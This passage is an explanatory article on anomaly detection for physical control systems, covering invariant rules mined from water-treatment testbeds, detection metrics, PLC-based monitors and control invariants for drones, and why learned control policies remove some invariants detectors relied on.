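# Anomaly detection for learned control policies that have no fixed physical invariants

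## What does an anomaly detector for a controlled physical system watch?

An anomaly detector for a controlled physical system, such as a waterworks, a drone or a robot arm, watches sensor readings and actuator commands for signs that the system has stopped behaving normally. The cause may be a worn part, a faulty instrument or an intruder. Most detectors rely on the fact that the measured quantities constrain one another. Engineers call a relation that holds throughout normal operation an invariant, and a broken invariant is grounds for an alarm.

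Some of the invariants a detector checks follow from physics. Many others come only from the written rules of the controller, which turns sensor readings into commands. Some controllers are now learned policies, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules, so a detector may lack some of the invariants it used to check.

### The loop and its notation

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems*, divide a feedback control system into four parts: the physical process, or plant; the sensors that observe it; the controller; and the actuators, such as valves and motors, that carry out its commands. Time runs in steps numbered $k$. The state $x_k$ is everything about the plant that matters for its future, the measurement $y_k$ is what the sensors report, and the action $u_k$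 is what the controller commands. The policy $\pi$ is the controller's way of getting from one to the other. Two further symbols help with faults: $z_k$ for the true value of the quantity a sensor measures, and $v_k$ for what the actuator really does. In a healthy loop, noise aside, four equations hold:

- $y_k = z_k$: the sensors report the truth.
- $u_k = \pi(y_k)$: the controller follows its own logic (many controllers also use earlier readings).
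- $v_k = u_k$: the actuators do as commanded.
- $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, v_k)$: the plant responds as its dynamics $f$ dictate.

A detector normally receives only $y$ and $u$. It cannot observe the true state, the true measured value or the true actuation, so it has to infer problems with them from contradictions between $y$ and $u$. Both streams must also come from a trusted source. A monitor on the supervisory network, where operators sit, receives only what the field controllers forward to it, so an intruder who has compromised a controller can send it any data they choose.

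Take a water tank 100 cm deep with an inlet valve, an outlet pump and a level sensor. Suppose that an open valve raises the level by 2 cm a minute and a running pump lowers it by 1.5 cm. Then

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + 2\,v^{\text{valve}}_k - 1.5\,v^{\text{pump}}_k,$$

where each $v$ is 1 for on and 0 for off. This is conservation of mass, written in centimetres. The tank has a real counterpart in the first of six stages of SWaT, a water treatment testbed described in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018): a valve admits raw water, pumps send it on, and level sensors tell the stage's controller when to switch them.

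### Three controllers for one tank

The simplest option is a set of threshold rules in a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs industrial machinery. *HyPLC* (2019), a paper on verifying PLC programs, gives the rules for this type of tank. The PLC shuts the inlet valve before the level passes an upper bound, and it stops the pump when the level or the flow through the pump falls too low. The trigger levels are inside the real safety limits, which leaves a margin. If, for example, the valve shuts at 80 cm and the pump stops at 25 cm, anyone with the program can state facts such as "below 25 cm the pump is off", and software can mine the same facts from recordings.

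A classical feedback law has no thresholds. Let the valve open by degrees, and let $e_k$ be the target level minus the measured one. A proportional-integral law changes the valve opening at each step by

$$\Delta u_k = K_p(e_k - e_{k-1}) + K_i\, e_k\, \Delta t .$$

With $K_p = 0.02$ and $K_i \Delta t = 0.01$, the valve opens by a further 7 percentage points when the error has just grown from 4 to 5 cm. The widely used PID law adds a derivative term. A linear quadratic regulator (LQR) instead uses gains computed from a model of the plant to balance control error against control effort. A few numbers fully determine how either controller behaves.

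A learned policy has no such short description. In reinforcement learning, designers write a reward, which is a score for each step, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the total score, usually in a simulator. In imitation learning, the algorithm adjusts them until the policy reproduces the recorded commands of a skilled operator or another controller. A reward for the tank that penalises spillage and the cost of electricity does not specify the level at which the pump stops, so the policy might pump mostly at night and keep the level high all day, or it might learn some other pattern.

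Policies of this kind already run real equipment. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes one that controlled the plasma in a fusion device of the Chinese company ENN. Any vertical displacement of the plasma in this device grows exponentially unless the controller corrects it. The policy took over in more than ten discharges. In seven representative ones, it typically held the plasma to an average error of 1 to 5 mm, about as well as the PID law in regular use and with less effort from the control coil. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, reports that several reinforcement-learning agents directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The company trained them in a simulator, then connected them to the existing control system to keep its safety functions.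 It claims 10 to 15% less amine and steam use, but those are its own first results, and the detailed evaluation was still under way.

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) discusses a learned policy that ran the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt for three days. The usual controller combines on-off rules with PID loops. The learned policy overwrote the supervisory rules every 180 seconds, choosing when to run two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store, while local PLC code still handled pumps and valves. It kept the heat store permanently active, often switched it between charging and discharging, and never used the second heat and power unit. Lademann and colleagues call this fundamentally different from the rule-based strategy. A detector fitted to recordings of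 the old controller would presumably have flagged much of those three days, even though nothing was wrong with the plant.

The policy also performed worse on the real plant than in simulation. In simulation, its operating cost was 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.8 for the rules. On the real plant, its cost was 8.6 cents, compared with 8.3 for the rules. The shortfall in supply temperature was 3.5 K under the policy and 1.1 K under the rules. The calibrated simulator evidently left out or misrepresented something about the plant, and a detector that used the same simulator to define normal behavior would have the same error.

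### Where trouble enters

Each of the four equations can fail, and each can fail through malice or bad luck.

| What happens | What fails | As an attack | As an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sensor reading | $y_k = z_k$ | Spoofing: a false offset, a replay of old readings, a frozen channel | Calibration drift, a stuck sensor, a stale data buffer |
| Altered command | $v_k = u_k$ | An actuator accepts an intruder's command | A jammed valve, a weak power supply |
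| Tampered controller | $u_k = \pi(y_k)$ | A rewritten control program | A software bug |
| Changed plant | $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, v_k)$ | Sabotage, such as an opened drain | Wear, a leak, a new component |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Nothing | None | A peak in demand, a new price tariff |

The equations are idealisations, and a detector that required them to hold exactly would raise alarms constantly. On EXL-50U, for instance, Xing and colleagues model the voltage that reaches the coils as the commanded voltage times a channel gain plus a bias, limited to the power supply's range, so the applied action differs from the commanded one even in normal operation.

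The last row poses a separate problem because nothing has broken, but the data are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the data engineers used to build the detector. Abshari and Sridhar (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, give the example of a temperature spike that may come from an attack on the equipment or from peak demand. A learned controller adds to the problem because its policy is also learned from data. Unfamiliar conditions may be harmless to the plant but still push the policy into states its training never covered.

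### Why an attack can look like an accident

When a tank's inlet valve opens, the level should rise. Urbina and colleagues observe that if it does not, the fault may lie with the controller, the actuator or the sensor, and the cause may be an attack or a broken device. The detector can identify the mismatch, but not whether someone caused it deliberately.

In *Identifiability-Aware, Cost-Aware Triage of Physical Faults and Measurement-Integrity Anomalies*, Ma, Dang and colleagues (2026) prove that if a sensor fault and an attack produce the same distribution of readings, no rule that uses only the readings can tell them apart better than chance. They also demonstrated this on two simulators, one of a chemical plant and one of a wind farm. For each, they took 36 attack runs (false offsets, replays and frozen channels), copied the readings exactly, and relabelled the copies as innocent faults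 such as a stale buffer. Their classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random attack above a random fault, was 0.500 on these pairs. The identical readings guaranteed that result, so it is useful mainly as a warning that a bigger network cannot help. Telling such cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a maintenance record, a second independent instrument or a security log.

It is easier to tell faults in the process itself from false readings, because a real fault tends to spread through physically coupled quantities while a false reading tends to stay on its own channel. Ma and colleagues separated the two with an AUC of 0.873 on the chemical plant and 0.895 on the wind farm. But in their setup, the false reading went only to the monitoring system. If it also reaches the controller, as it usually does in spoofing meant to cause damage, the controller acts on it and the disturbance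 may spread through the whole plant, making it harder to distinguish from a real fault.

Abshari and Sridhar conclude that a monitor should treat attacks and failures together as anomalies, since telling them apart in real time is often impractical and operators need the warning either way. Their examples are the 2010 Stuxnet attack on Iranian nuclear facilities and the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, which was triggered by a software bug and operator error and affected some 50 million people. Grouping the two seems right for raising the alarm but less so for testing a detector, because an attacker, unlike an accident, can adapt to the detector. In a companion paper, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues describe attackers who stay close to the system's expected behaviour and inject just enough false information at each step to reach their goal.

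### Residuals, thresholds and error rates

A detector usually measures a contradiction by the residual, $r_k = y_k - \hat{y}_k$, which is the difference between the measurement and the value a model predicts. The simplest test raises an alarm whenever $|r_k|$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Suppose the tank's detector predicts each reading from the previous one and the commands. Noise leaves $|r_k|$ at about 0.2 cm on average, and $\tau$ is 1.5 cm. If the controller commands the valve to open but it jams shut, the level fails to rise by the predicted 2 cm. The residual is then about −2 cm, and the alarm sounds within a minute.

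A leak of 0.5 cm a minute would hardly ever trip that test. Tests with a memory catch it. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the excess of the residuals over a small allowance $\delta$ and never drops below zero:

$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\; S_k + |r_k| - \delta).$$

With $\delta = 0.3$, the sum stays near zero in normal operation. The leak raises the average residual to about 0.5 cm, so the sum grows by roughly 0.2 per minute and passes a threshold of 2 in about ten minutes. Urbina and colleagues found that tests with memory outperformed single-step tests in their experiments.

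An intruder can also evade this detector by lowering the reported level by an extra 0.1 cm each minute, which changes the average residual so little that it stays below the allowance. After five hours the reading is 30 cm too low, and the tank is overflowing because the PLC shuts the valve only when the reported level reaches 80 cm.

Three measures describe how well a detector does:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of anomalous data points on which it raises an alarm.
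- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal data points on which it does so.
- The detection delay is the time from the start of an anomaly to the alarm.

A higher threshold lowers both rates and generally lengthens the delay, so a TPR means little without the FPR measured at the same threshold. Both rates also depend on whether the tester counts runs or time windows. On the simulated wind farm, Ma and colleagues' detector raised an alarm at some point in 27 of 30 fault runs, but on average the alarm was active in only 39% of the time windows it monitored in the fault runs. The first figure is the relevant one if a single alarm is enough to make somebody act; otherwise the second is. How low the FPR must be depends on how many data points the plant produces in a day. A ten-minute delay may be acceptable for a leaking tank, but an uncorrected plasma would be lost long before then.

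### What to compare behaviour with

Every residual presupposes a prediction, and the prediction has to come from somewhere. Urbina and colleagues compare two sources. An output-only model predicts the next reading from past readings:

$$\hat{y}_{k+1} = \alpha_0 + \sum_{i=k-N}^{k} \alpha_i y_i .$$

An input-output model also uses the commands, as in the linear form $x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k$, with $y_k = C x_k$. The input-output models did better in their experiments, and they have another advantage when the controller changes. An output-only model of the tank learns the pattern of filling and emptying that the threshold rules produce, which disappears when those rules are replaced. An input-output model learns how an open valve affects the level, and that effect is the same under any controller.

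Some of the tank's invariants still hold under a learned policy, but others may not. Mass balance is a plant relation, which follows from physics alone, so it still holds. "Below 25 cm the pump is off" is a controller relation, which holds only if training happened to produce it or engineers imposed it. The Darmstadt team imposed a rule of this kind when they blocked any command that would stop a heat and power unit within three hours of its start. How quickly the level returns to its target after a disturbance is a closed-loop relation, which depends on both the plant and the controller, and it may change in ways nobody has documented.

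One check on the controller carries over to learned policies. Urbina and colleagues' scheme includes a redundant controller that recomputes each command and compares the results. A second copy of a frozen policy, one whose parameters no longer change, can do the same if the policy is deterministic, and it would expose a tampered original. It can't reveal flaws in the policy itself, because if training left a bad response to some rare state, both copies issue the same bad command. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, that when physical systems are built around large pretrained networks, the networks' opaque, data-driven behaviour undercuts the assumption that engineers have an explicit specification to check against. A program of threshold rules specifies what the pump should be doing at 20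 cm. Under a learned policy, the pump may be running at 20 cm for a good reason, for a bad one, or because someone has spoofed the sensor, and it is an open question what a detector should compare that behaviour with in place of the missing rule.

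## How do invariant rules find attacks on an industrial plant?

Water plants suit invariant-based detection because their physics is simple and their controllers mostly switch pumps and valves at fixed levels. Engineers can derive some invariant rules by hand, and software can find many more in recorded data.

### A mass balance for one tank

Water barely compresses, so the volume in a tank changes only by what flows in and what flows out. In a tank with vertical walls and floor area $A$, the volume is $A$ times the level $L$. With the flows $Q$ in cubic metres per second,

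$$A\,\frac{dL}{dt} = Q_{\text{in}} - Q_{\text{out}} .$$

Over an interval $\Delta t$ so short that the flows hardly change, this becomes

$$\Delta L = \frac{\Delta t}{A}\,(Q_{\text{in}} - Q_{\text{out}}) .$$

If a tank has a floor area of 2 m², an inflow of 0.010 m³/s and an outflow of 0.004 m³/s, its level rises by $\tfrac{5}{2} \times 0.006 = 0.015$ m, or 15 mm, in 5 seconds. If an intruder makes the level sensor report a constant value, the measured change is 0 and the predicted change is 15 mm, so the residual is −15 mm. The calculation uses readings from two flow meters and a level sensor, along with the tank's floor area. It doesn't use the controller's rules, so the rule is a plant relation.

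In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) fit balances of this kind to recordings from SWaT, the water treatment testbed. They regress the change in a tank's level over 5 seconds on all the plant's flow meter readings, using a penalty that pushes the coefficients of irrelevant meters towards zero. A constant term accounts for sensor bias and losses that no meter records. By default, they keep an equation only if it explains at least 60% of the variance in the level changes. They set the tolerance at 1.5 times the 99.9th percentile of the residual's size in clean data. In one of SWaT's recorded attacks, the intruder lowered a level reading by 1 mm per second while the tank was filling. The reported level fell by 5 mm in each interval while the flow readings implied a rise, so the residual exceeded the tolerance.

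The other type of rule links an actuator to a flow meter. A pump should pass roughly its usual flow $\bar f$ when it is on and none when it is off, so the residual is the measured flow minus $\bar f$ in the first case and the measured flow itself in the second. The check skips switching periods, when the flow is still rising or falling. This rule caught an attack in which the intruder turned off a pump and its standby kept the water flowing, because the meter measured flow while the first pump was off. An operator who changed to the standby pump for maintenance would presumably break the same rule.

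An intruder can still evade such rules by making a false reading drift slowly enough to stay within the tolerance. An intruder who also controls the inflow meter can report 0.004 m³/s there, so that the equation predicts the constant level the intruder reports. More rules make evasion harder, since the intruder has to falsify more channels consistently.

### Rules from the plant's design

Further rules traditionally come from design documents. In an early experiment, described in *Using Process Invariants to Detect Cyber Attacks on a Water Treatment System*, Adepu and Mathur (2016) derived one invariant from one sub-process and coded it into the corresponding controller. They tested it against three types of stealthy attack, launched in different system states to make a tank overflow or reduce output. They report that even this simple experiment exposed difficulties in running such a check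 on an operating plant.

Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection*, illustrate the method with a diagram of a tank, its inlet valve and its pump. When the level is low, the inlet valve is open. When the level is high, the level in a tank further on is low and the valve between them is open, the pump is on. Both are controller relations, since nothing in physics forces a valve to open when a tank runs low. (The formula they print for the inlet valve has "high" where their text has "low", a small example of how easily errors enter handwritten rules.)

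Engineers' rules take expert time to write and cover little of a plant. Feng and colleagues obtained 22 rules for WADI, a water distribution testbed with 103 recorded channels, with help from the system's operators. SWaT already had 38. Most of these rules connect devices in the same stage or in neighbouring ones, so they may miss an attack that is visible only in the combined state of distant stages.

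### Mining rules from a log

Feng and colleagues therefore extract rules automatically from a log of normal operation. A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about one time step, such as "the pump is on" or "the level is below 25 cm". The support $\sigma(X)$ of a set of predicates $X$ is the fraction of time steps at which all of them hold. A rule $X \Rightarrow Y$, in which no predicate appears on both sides, counts as an invariant if

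$$\frac{\sigma(X \cup Y)}{\sigma(X)} = 1 .$$

This ratio is the rule's confidence. Suppose a log of the tank covers 10,000 minutes, the level is below 25 cm in 400 of them, and the pump is off in all 400. Then $\sigma(X)$ and $\sigma(X \cup Y)$ are both 0.04, so the confidence is 1 and "below 25 cm the pump is off" is an invariant. If the pump ran in just one of those 400 minutes, the confidence would be 0.9975 and the rule would not be an invariant.

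Each state an actuator can take gives an obvious predicate. A sensor reading can take infinitely many values, so the software has to divide them sensibly, and Feng and colleagues use two methods to do this.

One method uses the change in a reading from each time step to the next, $\Delta x_t = x_{t+1} - x_t$. It assumes that the plant is always in one of $K$ hidden control states, and that in state $k$ the reading changes by a fixed amount $\mu_k$ plus normally distributed noise. All the changes in the log then come from a mixture of $K$ bell curves, known as a Gaussian mixture. The fitting algorithm alternates between two calculations: how probably each change belongs to each curve, and what mean, spread and weight each curve should have given those probabilities. Feng and colleagues repeat the fit for several values of $K$ and keep the model with the lowest Bayesian information criterion,

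$$\text{BIC} = -2 \log p + \kappa \log n ,$$

where $p$ is the likelihood of the data, $\kappa$ the number of parameters and $n$ the number of data points. An additional curve therefore has to improve the fit enough to pay for its parameters. Each curve becomes a predicate, which holds when a change most probably belongs to it.

In the tank whose valve adds 2 cm a minute and whose pump removes 1.5 cm, the changes in level cluster around 0, 2, −1.5 and 0.5 cm. The miner could find the rule that a change in the 2 cm cluster means the valve is open and the pump is stopped, which captures conservation of mass without a flow meter. But if noise causes an average error of 0.2 cm, the clusters at 0 and 0.5 cm overlap. Roughly one in six of their changes then falls in the wrong cluster, so no rule that separates the two can reach a confidence of 1.

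During monitoring, a change that fits none of the curves counts as an outlier. (The printed condition for this compares membership probabilities, which always sum to 1, so strictly speaking no change could ever meet it. The raw densities of the curves are presumably what Feng and colleagues had in mind.)

The other method looks for the readings at which actuators switch. For each type of switch, such as a valve going from open to shut, the software collects the sensor readings from every moment at which it happened. It then tries to predict each sensor's reading at those moments from the other sensors, using a linear regression that penalises non-zero coefficients. If the prediction falls within a small margin $\epsilon$ every time, the software has found a trigger, and it creates two predicates for the situations before and after the switch:

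$$x_i < \sum_j \alpha_j x_j + \alpha_0 - \epsilon , \qquad x_i > \sum_j \alpha_j x_j + \alpha_0 + \epsilon .$$

When no other sensor matters, the sum disappears and the trigger is a simple threshold. For the tank's inlet valve, this would recover the 80 cm level at which the PLC shuts it. The method works only if the controller switches at repeatable readings, which a learned policy need not do. It also misses nonlinear triggers, which is why Feng and colleagues found no predicates for several actuator changes.

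With thousands of possible combinations, some will hold throughout a log by coincidence. To exclude these, a rule with the predicates $Z = X \cup Y$ must satisfy a minimum support condition,

$$\sigma(Z) > \max\big(\gamma \min_i \sigma(z_i),\; \theta\big) ,$$

where the $z_i$ are the individual predicates. A rule can never hold more often than its rarest predicate does, so $\gamma$ asks for a certain share of that maximum. This is fairer than one fixed bar, because a pump that runs 5% of the time can't take part in a rule with 50% support. The floor $\theta$ excludes conditions too rare to support any conclusion.

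The search then uses a technique from shopping-basket analysis. The CFP-growth++ algorithm finds all sets of predicates that occur together often enough. The software keeps a set only if adding any other predicate would lower its support, because a smaller set with the same support would add no detection power. It then splits each remaining set into the left and right sides of a rule wherever the confidence is 1.

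Feng and colleagues set $\gamma$ and $\theta$ using a separate stretch of clean data, so they need no recorded attacks. Any alarm on this data is false, so the share of data points with alarms estimates the FPR. They try a grid of values and choose the pair that yields the most rules while the estimated FPR stays below a limit and the checks take less than a second per data point.

### Results on two water testbeds

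WADI is a scaled-down city water network with two raw water tanks, elevated reservoirs, six consumer tanks and a return line. Its data, recorded once per second, cover 14 normal days followed by two days of attacks. The experimenters acted as an insider who knew the process and had access to the communication channels, and launched 15 types of attack, including tank overflows, a leak from the main pipe and a slow draining of the reservoir. SWaT has 24 sensors and 27 actuators, and its data cover seven normal days followed by four days with 36 attacks. On each testbed, Feng and colleagues mined rules from the first part of the normal data and reserved the last two normal days for tuning.

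They compared the mined rules with the engineers' rules and with an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network. The LSTM predicted the next sensor readings from the previous 60 seconds of readings and actuator states, and raised an alarm when the residual exceeded a threshold. In the table, "strict" means an FPR limit of 0.01% on the tuning data, and "loose" means a limit of 0.1%.

| Testbed | Detector | Rules | TPR | FPR | Attacks found |
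|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WADI | Engineers' rules | 22 | 46% | 0.60% | 11–14 of 15 |
| WADI | LSTM, strict | – | 12% | 0.03% | 2 of 15 |
| WADI | LSTM, loose | – | 43% | 0.12% | 7–8 of 15 |
| WADI | Mined rules, strict | 3,259 | 41% | 0.02% | 14 of 15 |
| WADI | Mined rules, loose | 45,847 | 47% | 0.21% | 15 of 15 |
| SWaT | Engineers' rules | 38 | 76% | 0.51% | 15–18 of 36 |
| SWaT | LSTM, strict | – | 7% | 0.04% | 6 of 36 |
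| SWaT | LSTM, loose | – | 62% | 0.57% | 9–11 of 36 |
| SWaT | Mined rules, strict | 5,805 | 71% | 0.03% | 15–19 of 36 |
| SWaT | Mined rules, loose | 17,737 | 79% | 0.12% | 31–33 of 36 |

An attack counts as found if the TPR within it exceeds $k$ times the detector's overall FPR. Each range in the last column runs from the result at $k = 5$, the stricter threshold, to the result at $k = 1$.

The clearest advantage of mined rules over the engineers' rules is that they raise fewer false alarms. At one data point per second, the engineers' FPR of 0.51% means about seven minutes of false alarms a day, compared with less than two minutes for the loosely tuned mined rules on SWaT. Part of the reason is that mining fits thresholds to the sensors' noise. One of WADI's handwritten rules required a valve to be shut whenever a tank's level was below 60, and it caused 55 false positives. The mined version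 set the threshold at about 59.04 and caused none. Mining also found connections that nobody had written down. No engineers' rule covered an attack meant to burst pipes by manipulating two of WADI's pumps, but a mined rule linking one of those pumps to two others flagged 95% of the attack's data points. About 65% of SWaT's mined rules link stages that are not neighbours.

The TPR on SWaT can be misleading because it depends heavily on one attack. Nijsse and colleagues report that this attack, on the filtration stage, lasted ten hours. At their sampling interval, that is about 7,200 of the 10,931 attack rows, so a detector could reach a TPR of about 66% by flagging only that attack's rows. When Feng and colleagues averaged the TPR over attack types instead, it fell from 79% to 49% for the loosely tuned rules and from 76% to 30% for the engineers' rules.

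The comparison with the LSTM also calls for some caution. Feng and colleagues attribute its poor results to sensor noise, which blurs the boundary between normal and abnormal residuals, and to attacks that change readings only slightly at each step. But the LSTM's alarm tested each step in isolation, and Urbina and colleagues found that tests that also use earlier steps do better. SWaT's chemical analysers also drift by up to 18 standard deviations between the normal days and the attack days, which Nijsse and colleagues attribute to spent reagents and fouled probes. The F1 of their own neural detector (a combined measure of missed and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.27 to 0.756 after they dropped those channels and repaired a scaling fault. The same drift may have affected the LSTM, whose FPR on SWaT was nearly six times the limit set in tuning.

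### Why later counts are lower

Later work on the same SWaT recording reports much lower counts than 33 of 36. Nijsse and colleagues cover 12 attacks with five mined invariants (three pump or valve couplings and two mass balances) and 20 with nine (six couplings and three balances). Their total is 35 because they count each unbroken stretch of attack data as one attack. According to Nijsse and colleagues, an audit by Geumhwan Cho (2026), *Attack-level failure analysis of invariant-rule-based anomaly detection in industrial control systems*, found that mined invariants flagged only 13 to 16 of the 36.

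Some of the difference comes from what counts as a detection. Nijsse and colleagues want several plants to train a shared detector without revealing their data, and they use the rules to reject falsified training data rather than to raise live alarms. A plant's batch is inadmissible if more than 1% of its rows break a rule, and an attack counts as covered if its data would fail that test. For the loosely tuned rules of Feng and colleagues, which have an FPR of 0.12%, the threshold is between 0.12% of an attack's data points (at $k = 1$) and 0.6% (at $k = 5$). In a ten-minute attack, one second of alarm is enough at $k = 1$ and four seconds at $k = 5$, so a false alarm during the attack could turn a miss into a detection. Still, the number of detected attacks dropped only from 33 to 31 between those two thresholds, so a threshold of 1% would probably not have lowered it much further.

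The choice of rules seems to matter more. Feng and colleagues' two SWaT settings both use $\gamma = 0.9$ and differ only in the floor $\theta$, which is 0.32 under strict tuning and 0.08 under loose tuning. The roughly 12,000 rules added by loose tuning must therefore all describe combinations of conditions that hold between 8% and 32% of the time. Adding them raised the number of attacks found from 19 to 33 at $k = 1$. Without them, the mined rules found about as many attacks as the 38 engineers' rules or the nine physical ones. Even the loose setting would have excluded the tank's low-level cut-off, which has a support of 4%, although it is one of the rules an operator would most want to check.

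The small sets also consist almost entirely of plant relations, and some attacks leave those intact. *SRLR* (2025), a paper on recovering a PLC's logic from data, helps show how many by sorting SWaT's 36 attacks by target: 19 tamper with actuator values, 6 falsify sensor values that depend on actuators, and 11 falsify sensor values that do not. If an intruder starts a pump at the wrong moment and every meter reads correctly, the flow rises, the level falls as it should, and the mass balance holds. To catch this, a detector needs a rule for when the controller leaves the pump off. The rules mined by Feng and colleagues include many such controller relations.

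Missing meters also limit invariant rules. On WADI, Nijsse and colleagues found no reliable mass balance because consumers' demand is unmetered, and their seven couplings cover 3 of 14 attacks. They attribute Cho's low count to attacks on unmetered stages and attacks that stay within normal noise, but they don't give the rules or the criterion behind that count.

The nine rules cover 20 attacks, but Nijsse and colleagues found them by relaxing their mining thresholds after the five-rule set had missed the ten-hour attack. The relaxed set catches that attack (89% of the attack's rows break one balance), but the share of normal rows that break a rule rises from 0.21% to 0.36%. A handful of physical rules on a well-metered plant can therefore realistically be expected to catch about a third to a half of the attacks. The count of 31 to 33 shows that a much larger rule set can do better, but it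 comes from one study of one four-day recording, with a lenient criterion.

### Other sources of rules

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that rules mined from normal data can have a high false positive rate if the log covers only part of the plant's operation, because the rules treat everything missing from the log as abnormal. One remedy is to add examples of abnormal behaviour. According to Feng and colleagues, Chen and colleagues did this for SWaT in *Learning from Mutants*, using copies of code with small deliberate errors, called mutated programs. They trained a classifier to separate the resulting sensor data from normal data, then used statistical model checking, which tests a property on many sample runs, to decide whether the boundary it had learned was an invariant. Feng and colleagues point out that these invariants relate sensor readings to one another but leave out the actuators.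 The approach also depends on how closely the effects of coding errors resemble those of the attacks and faults a plant will face.

Language models may reduce the work of deriving rules from a plant's physics. *InvarLLM* (2024) describes that work as case-by-case analysis by people who know the system, and proposes using a language model to help extract physical invariants. Its examples also include vehicles, where wheel speed, steering angle and acceleration constrain one another. Any relation a model suggests still has to hold in the plant's own data before a detector can rely on it.

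A more thoroughly tested improvement makes the rules depend on what the plant is doing. A rule that must always hold has to allow everything the plant ever does, so its bounds are loose. *SAIN*, by Abbas, Ozmen and colleagues, shows this on a miniature factory in which a gripper arm carries workpieces to a warehouse rack in eight steps. In the sixth step the arm should only rotate, and it may hit the rack if it also moves horizontally. A rule mined from the whole log permits horizontal movement over the full range of positions, because the arm moves that way in other steps.

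SAIN starts from the PLC program. It parses the code, identifies each step of the process and the conditions for passing to the next, and works out which sensor values and settings determine each actuator command. This gives rule templates with the numbers missing. SAIN then splits the log of normal operation by step and fills in the numbers for each step from its part of the log. In the sixth step, the rule becomes that the horizontal motor is off. Splitting the log by step also tightens the bounds on readings. The arm's rotation sensor may read up to 5,350 late in the sequence but no more than 30 in the first step. When an attacker raised that reading by about 2 units per control cycle in the first step, the monitor detected the attack when the reading reached 30.1, before any damage.

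SAIN detected all 17 attacks that Abbas and colleagues staged, 15 on the factory and two on a simulated chemical plant. Their reimplementation of Feng and colleagues' mining method detected 5, and VetPLC, an earlier system that adds timing rules, detected 6. On the factory, SAIN wrongly flagged 2% of legitimate changes to the PLC's variables, compared with 51% for the mined rules and 25% for VetPLC. These are percentages of requested changes, not seconds of data, so they can't be compared with the 0.12% from SWaT. Abbas and colleagues also chose attacks to show how an intruder can evade rules with loose bounds, which explains much of the gap in detections. The gap in false alarms is harder to dismiss, because the factory's quantities move together in different combinations at different steps, and a miner that ignores the steps mistakes some of these temporary correlations for permanent rules.

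The monitor runs inside the PLC and lengthens its control cycle only from 36 to 37.1 milliseconds. However, it checks only outside requests to change the PLC's variables, so it does not check for false values from a physically manipulated sensor. The method also assumes that the program implements its steps correctly, and operators have to regenerate the rules whenever the code changes. SAIN could not extract steps from a controller without a readable program, such as a neural network.

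## How do control invariants find attacks on drones and rovers?

A drone responds predictably to its autopilot's commands, although it has no fixed switching levels like those of a water tank. When the autopilot commands a roll (a sideways tilt) of 20°, the drone tilts to about 20°, and how it gets there depends on its weight, frame and control settings. In *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018) call this kind of relation a control invariant, and they built a monitor that checks it during flight.

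The main example is an attack on the gyroscope, the sensor that measures how fast the drone rotates. Sound at the sensor's resonant frequency can make it report rotation that isn't happening. The controller then tries to correct a tilt that doesn't exist, which makes the drone oscillate and crash. The control program still runs as written, so security software that looks for tampered code doesn't detect the attack.

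### Fitting a model to test missions

The method starts with recordings of normal missions. A generator creates each mission by combining permitted operations, such as taking off, flying to a waypoint, hovering and landing, and choosing random values for their settings. In simulators, it also adds wind. The log records the targets set by the navigation software and the vehicle's response. Choi and colleagues used 20 missions per vehicle, although for one quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) the fit stopped improving after about five missions.

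This small number of missions is enough because the form of the equations is known in advance. Each family of vehicles has a template, a set of equations with the coefficients missing. Half of the template describes the vehicle's motion and comes from textbooks. For a quadrotor, for example, it describes how the craft rolls when one rotor speeds up and the opposite one slows down. The other half describes the controller as a basic PID law. Real autopilots are more elaborate, but Choi and colleagues argue that this simplification causes much smaller errors than an attack does.

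Finding the missing coefficients from recorded inputs and outputs is called system identification, and it is a standard technique in control engineering. Software searches for the values that best reproduce the log, which took less than a minute per vehicle. The result has the form

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B\,\phi^*_k, \qquad \hat\phi_k = C x_k + D\,\phi^*_k ,$$

where $\phi^*_k$ is the target roll angle, $\hat\phi_k$ is the predicted one, and $x_k$ is a set of three numbers that summarises the recent behaviour of the whole loop. For the roll angle of a 3DR IRIS+ quadrotor running the ArduCopter autopilot, the identified $D$ is zero. Written out for the three numbers in the state, with some coefficients rounded, the other matrices give

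$$\begin{aligned} x^{(1)}_{k+1} &= 0.988\,x^{(1)}_k - 0.049\,x^{(2)}_k - 0.0242\,x^{(3)}_k + 0.0025\,\phi^*_k , \\ x^{(2)}_{k+1} &= 0.9999\,x^{(2)}_k + 0.0025\,x^{(1)}_k , \\ x^{(3)}_{k+1} &= x^{(3)}_k + 0.0025\,x^{(2)}_k , \\ \hat\phi_k &= 1.87\,x^{(1)}_k + 16.87\,x^{(2)}_k + 10.06\,x^{(3)}_k . \end{aligned}$$

The recurring 0.0025 appears to be the time step in seconds, which would mean 400 predictions a second. Since $D$ is zero, a new target has no immediate effect on the roll angle and acts only through the state. If the target stays at 10°, the predicted roll settles at about 10.4°, so the model is slightly wrong even in steady flight.

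### From prediction errors to an alarm

The monitor runs inside the vehicle's control loop. Manufacturers often supply only the compiled program, so Choi and colleagues worked out how to insert the monitor without the source code. They identify the control loop as a function that runs very often while its caller runs only once, and the roll angle as the variable in memory whose values best match the model's.

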